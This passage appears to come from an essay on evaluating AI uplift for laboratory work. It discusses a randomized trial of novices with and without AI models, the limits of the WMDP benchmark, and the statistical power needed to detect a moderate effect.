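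Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The main outcome was whether someone completed a core set of laboratory tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

So a model can have extensive knowledge and still make little difference to what a user achieves. The novices had to ask the right questions, recognise bad answers, and do delicate work by hand. WMDP doesn't test any of these skills, so a high score doesn't show that users have them, and a model that scores low could still help if it has a search engine.

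But the trial's result is also a null result, so the same caution applies. With about 76 people in each group, the 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. Participants with AI also did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though not significantly. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, such as a rise from 7% to 30%, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

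The trial by Hong and colleagues also provides little evidence about later models or more experienced users. The participants in Anthropic's exercises were experts, and most said that Mythos 5.2 made an otherwise impossible deadline feasible. To find out whether current models help novices, researchers would have to repeat the trial with more people. They would need about 320 participants in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.
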